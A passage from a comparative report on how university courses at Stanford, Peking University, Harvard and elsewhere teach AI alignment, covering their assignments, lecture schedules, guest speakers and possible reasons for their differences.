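Stanford's homework is also technical, but students build much more of the software. They write the tokenizer, the model and the optimizer, then speed up the model with their own code for the chip. They also fit a scaling law and turn raw web pages into training data. Only the last of the five assignments concerns alignment and reasoning. In it, students use SFT and reinforcement learning to train a model to solve mathematics problems, and an optional second part covers safety alignment with methods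 such as DPO. Students get little starter code and may not consult existing implementations.

The two approaches teach different skills. A Stanford student would learn how each component works by writing it, but could finish the course without training a model on human preferences, because the DPO exercise is optional. A student with Align-Anything could quickly compare SFT, DPO and PPO on a large image-and-text model. The Peking University course may also include exercises like Stanford's, since its teachers could use other software alongside the platform.

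Other courses also teach alignment as one stage in developing a language model. The University of Washington's ten-week *CSED 503, Spring 2026* (2026) schedules post-training and alignment for week 6 and evaluation and safety for week 8. Kun Yuan's separate course at Peking University, *Introduction to Foundation Models* (2025), followed a similar plan. Its lecture on alignment, the 19th, came after lectures on efficient fine-tuning and efficient inference, and covered SFT, RLHF and PPO.

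Yang and Zhu's course has "Alignment" in its title, so it probably spends more time on the subject than these courses do. It may fall between Stanford's course, where three of 19 sessions are about post-training or alignment, and a full alignment course like UMass's. This is a guess based on the title and the catalogue line.

Preference training is also common homework in the West. In *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026), students fine-tune an open model with about one billion parameters, then train it further on preferences or rewards. They must analyse where alignment helps, where it hurts and why. This analysis would be a useful addition to any exercise that uses a training framework. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) also includes hands-on homework and demonstrations of fine-tuning, partly using computing tools donated by the company Thinking Machines.

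### What explains the differences?

Course type is the best-supported explanation for the differences between the courses. Stanford and UMass taught in the same country in the same term, but Stanford's course had one session mainly on preference learning and none on oversight or risk, while UMass's had eight sessions on the three subjects. Stanford's course and Yuan's in Beijing both left alignment until late in the term and concentrated on training methods. A course that has to explain how chips, data and language models work has less time for other subjects. This would account for much of what is known about Yang and Zhu's course without invoking national attitudes, but it can't be checked properly until their lecture list is available.

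The instructors' published materials are clearly linked to their research. Yang's research profile at Peking University includes game theory, as does his tutorial outline, and Safe RLHF shares PKU-Alignment's focus on safer language models. The lectures may have the same emphasis, but this is an inference, and Zhu, whose other courses are on cognitive reasoning and computer vision, may give them a different one.

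Barak, the Harvard instructor, also works at OpenAI, which affected who spoke in his course. The course page discloses this job as a potential conflict of interest. Four of the ten guest lecturers named on the schedule were from OpenAI, including its chief economist and a member of its product policy team. A reader commenting on *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025) quotes Barak's remark that speakers from OpenAI are easier for him to get. The reader was surprised, because many AI safety programmes have found speakers from across the field, and suggested sending more cold emails.

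Another reader, commenting on the teaching assistant's account, feared that courses so close to OpenAI would dismiss the dangers of recursive self-improvement. Harvard's course spent a whole session on the subject, which partly addresses this worry, but the schedule doesn't show how critically the class discussed it. In their feedback, students asked for more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims.

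The Western courses also influence one another. Barak presented deliberative alignment as a guest speaker at Princeton in March 2025. This method, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers, was later on Harvard's reading list and Oxford's syllabus. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, spoke at both Princeton and Harvard, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda was on the programme at both Harvard and Oxford. Similarities between these courses are weak evidence of a general Western approach because some of the similarities come from the same few people.

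Students' needs could plausibly explain the difference, but the evidence is mixed. The Harvard teaching assistant thought the course would have gone less well with undergraduates, because it relied on students to take loosely defined projects seriously. A class that ranges from undergraduates to doctoral students, as at Peking University, might do better with a shared platform and clearly defined exercises. However, second- and third-year undergraduates helped write Harvard's fall 2026 lecture notes, so a research seminar can evidently admit some undergraduates. Harvard students also asked for more technical lectures and optional problem sets, according to a summary of questionnaire responses that the teaching assistant produced with ChatGPT. Only 21 of the 69 students answered the questionnaire, although he found the responses to the university's own survey very similar.

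Chinese universities may also be responding to a demand for engineers. The Shanghai Jiao Tong slides, from the research group GAIR, list a large talent shortage among the problems caused by rapid progress in AI, and present new language-model courses as the universities' response. The slides also say that safety controls and evaluation lag behind the technology. This shortage could therefore be a reason to teach either model-building or safety, and the slides don't give Peking University's own reasons.

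Each university's institutional setting has clearly shaped the practical work. Peking University's students can do their homework on Huawei's processors, while Stanford's teachers thank a cloud company for sponsoring their class's computing. Yang also leads a centre that presents language models to businesses as a way to control risk and become more competitive, which could favour practical methods in his teaching. Neither Yang nor Zhu has described a connection between the centre and the course.

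There is no direct evidence that the Peking University course omits catastrophic risk, let alone that political pressure keeps it out. The group quoted the public warning about extinction in a paper for a Chinese national conference, which suggests that its members felt free to raise the subject with Chinese academics.
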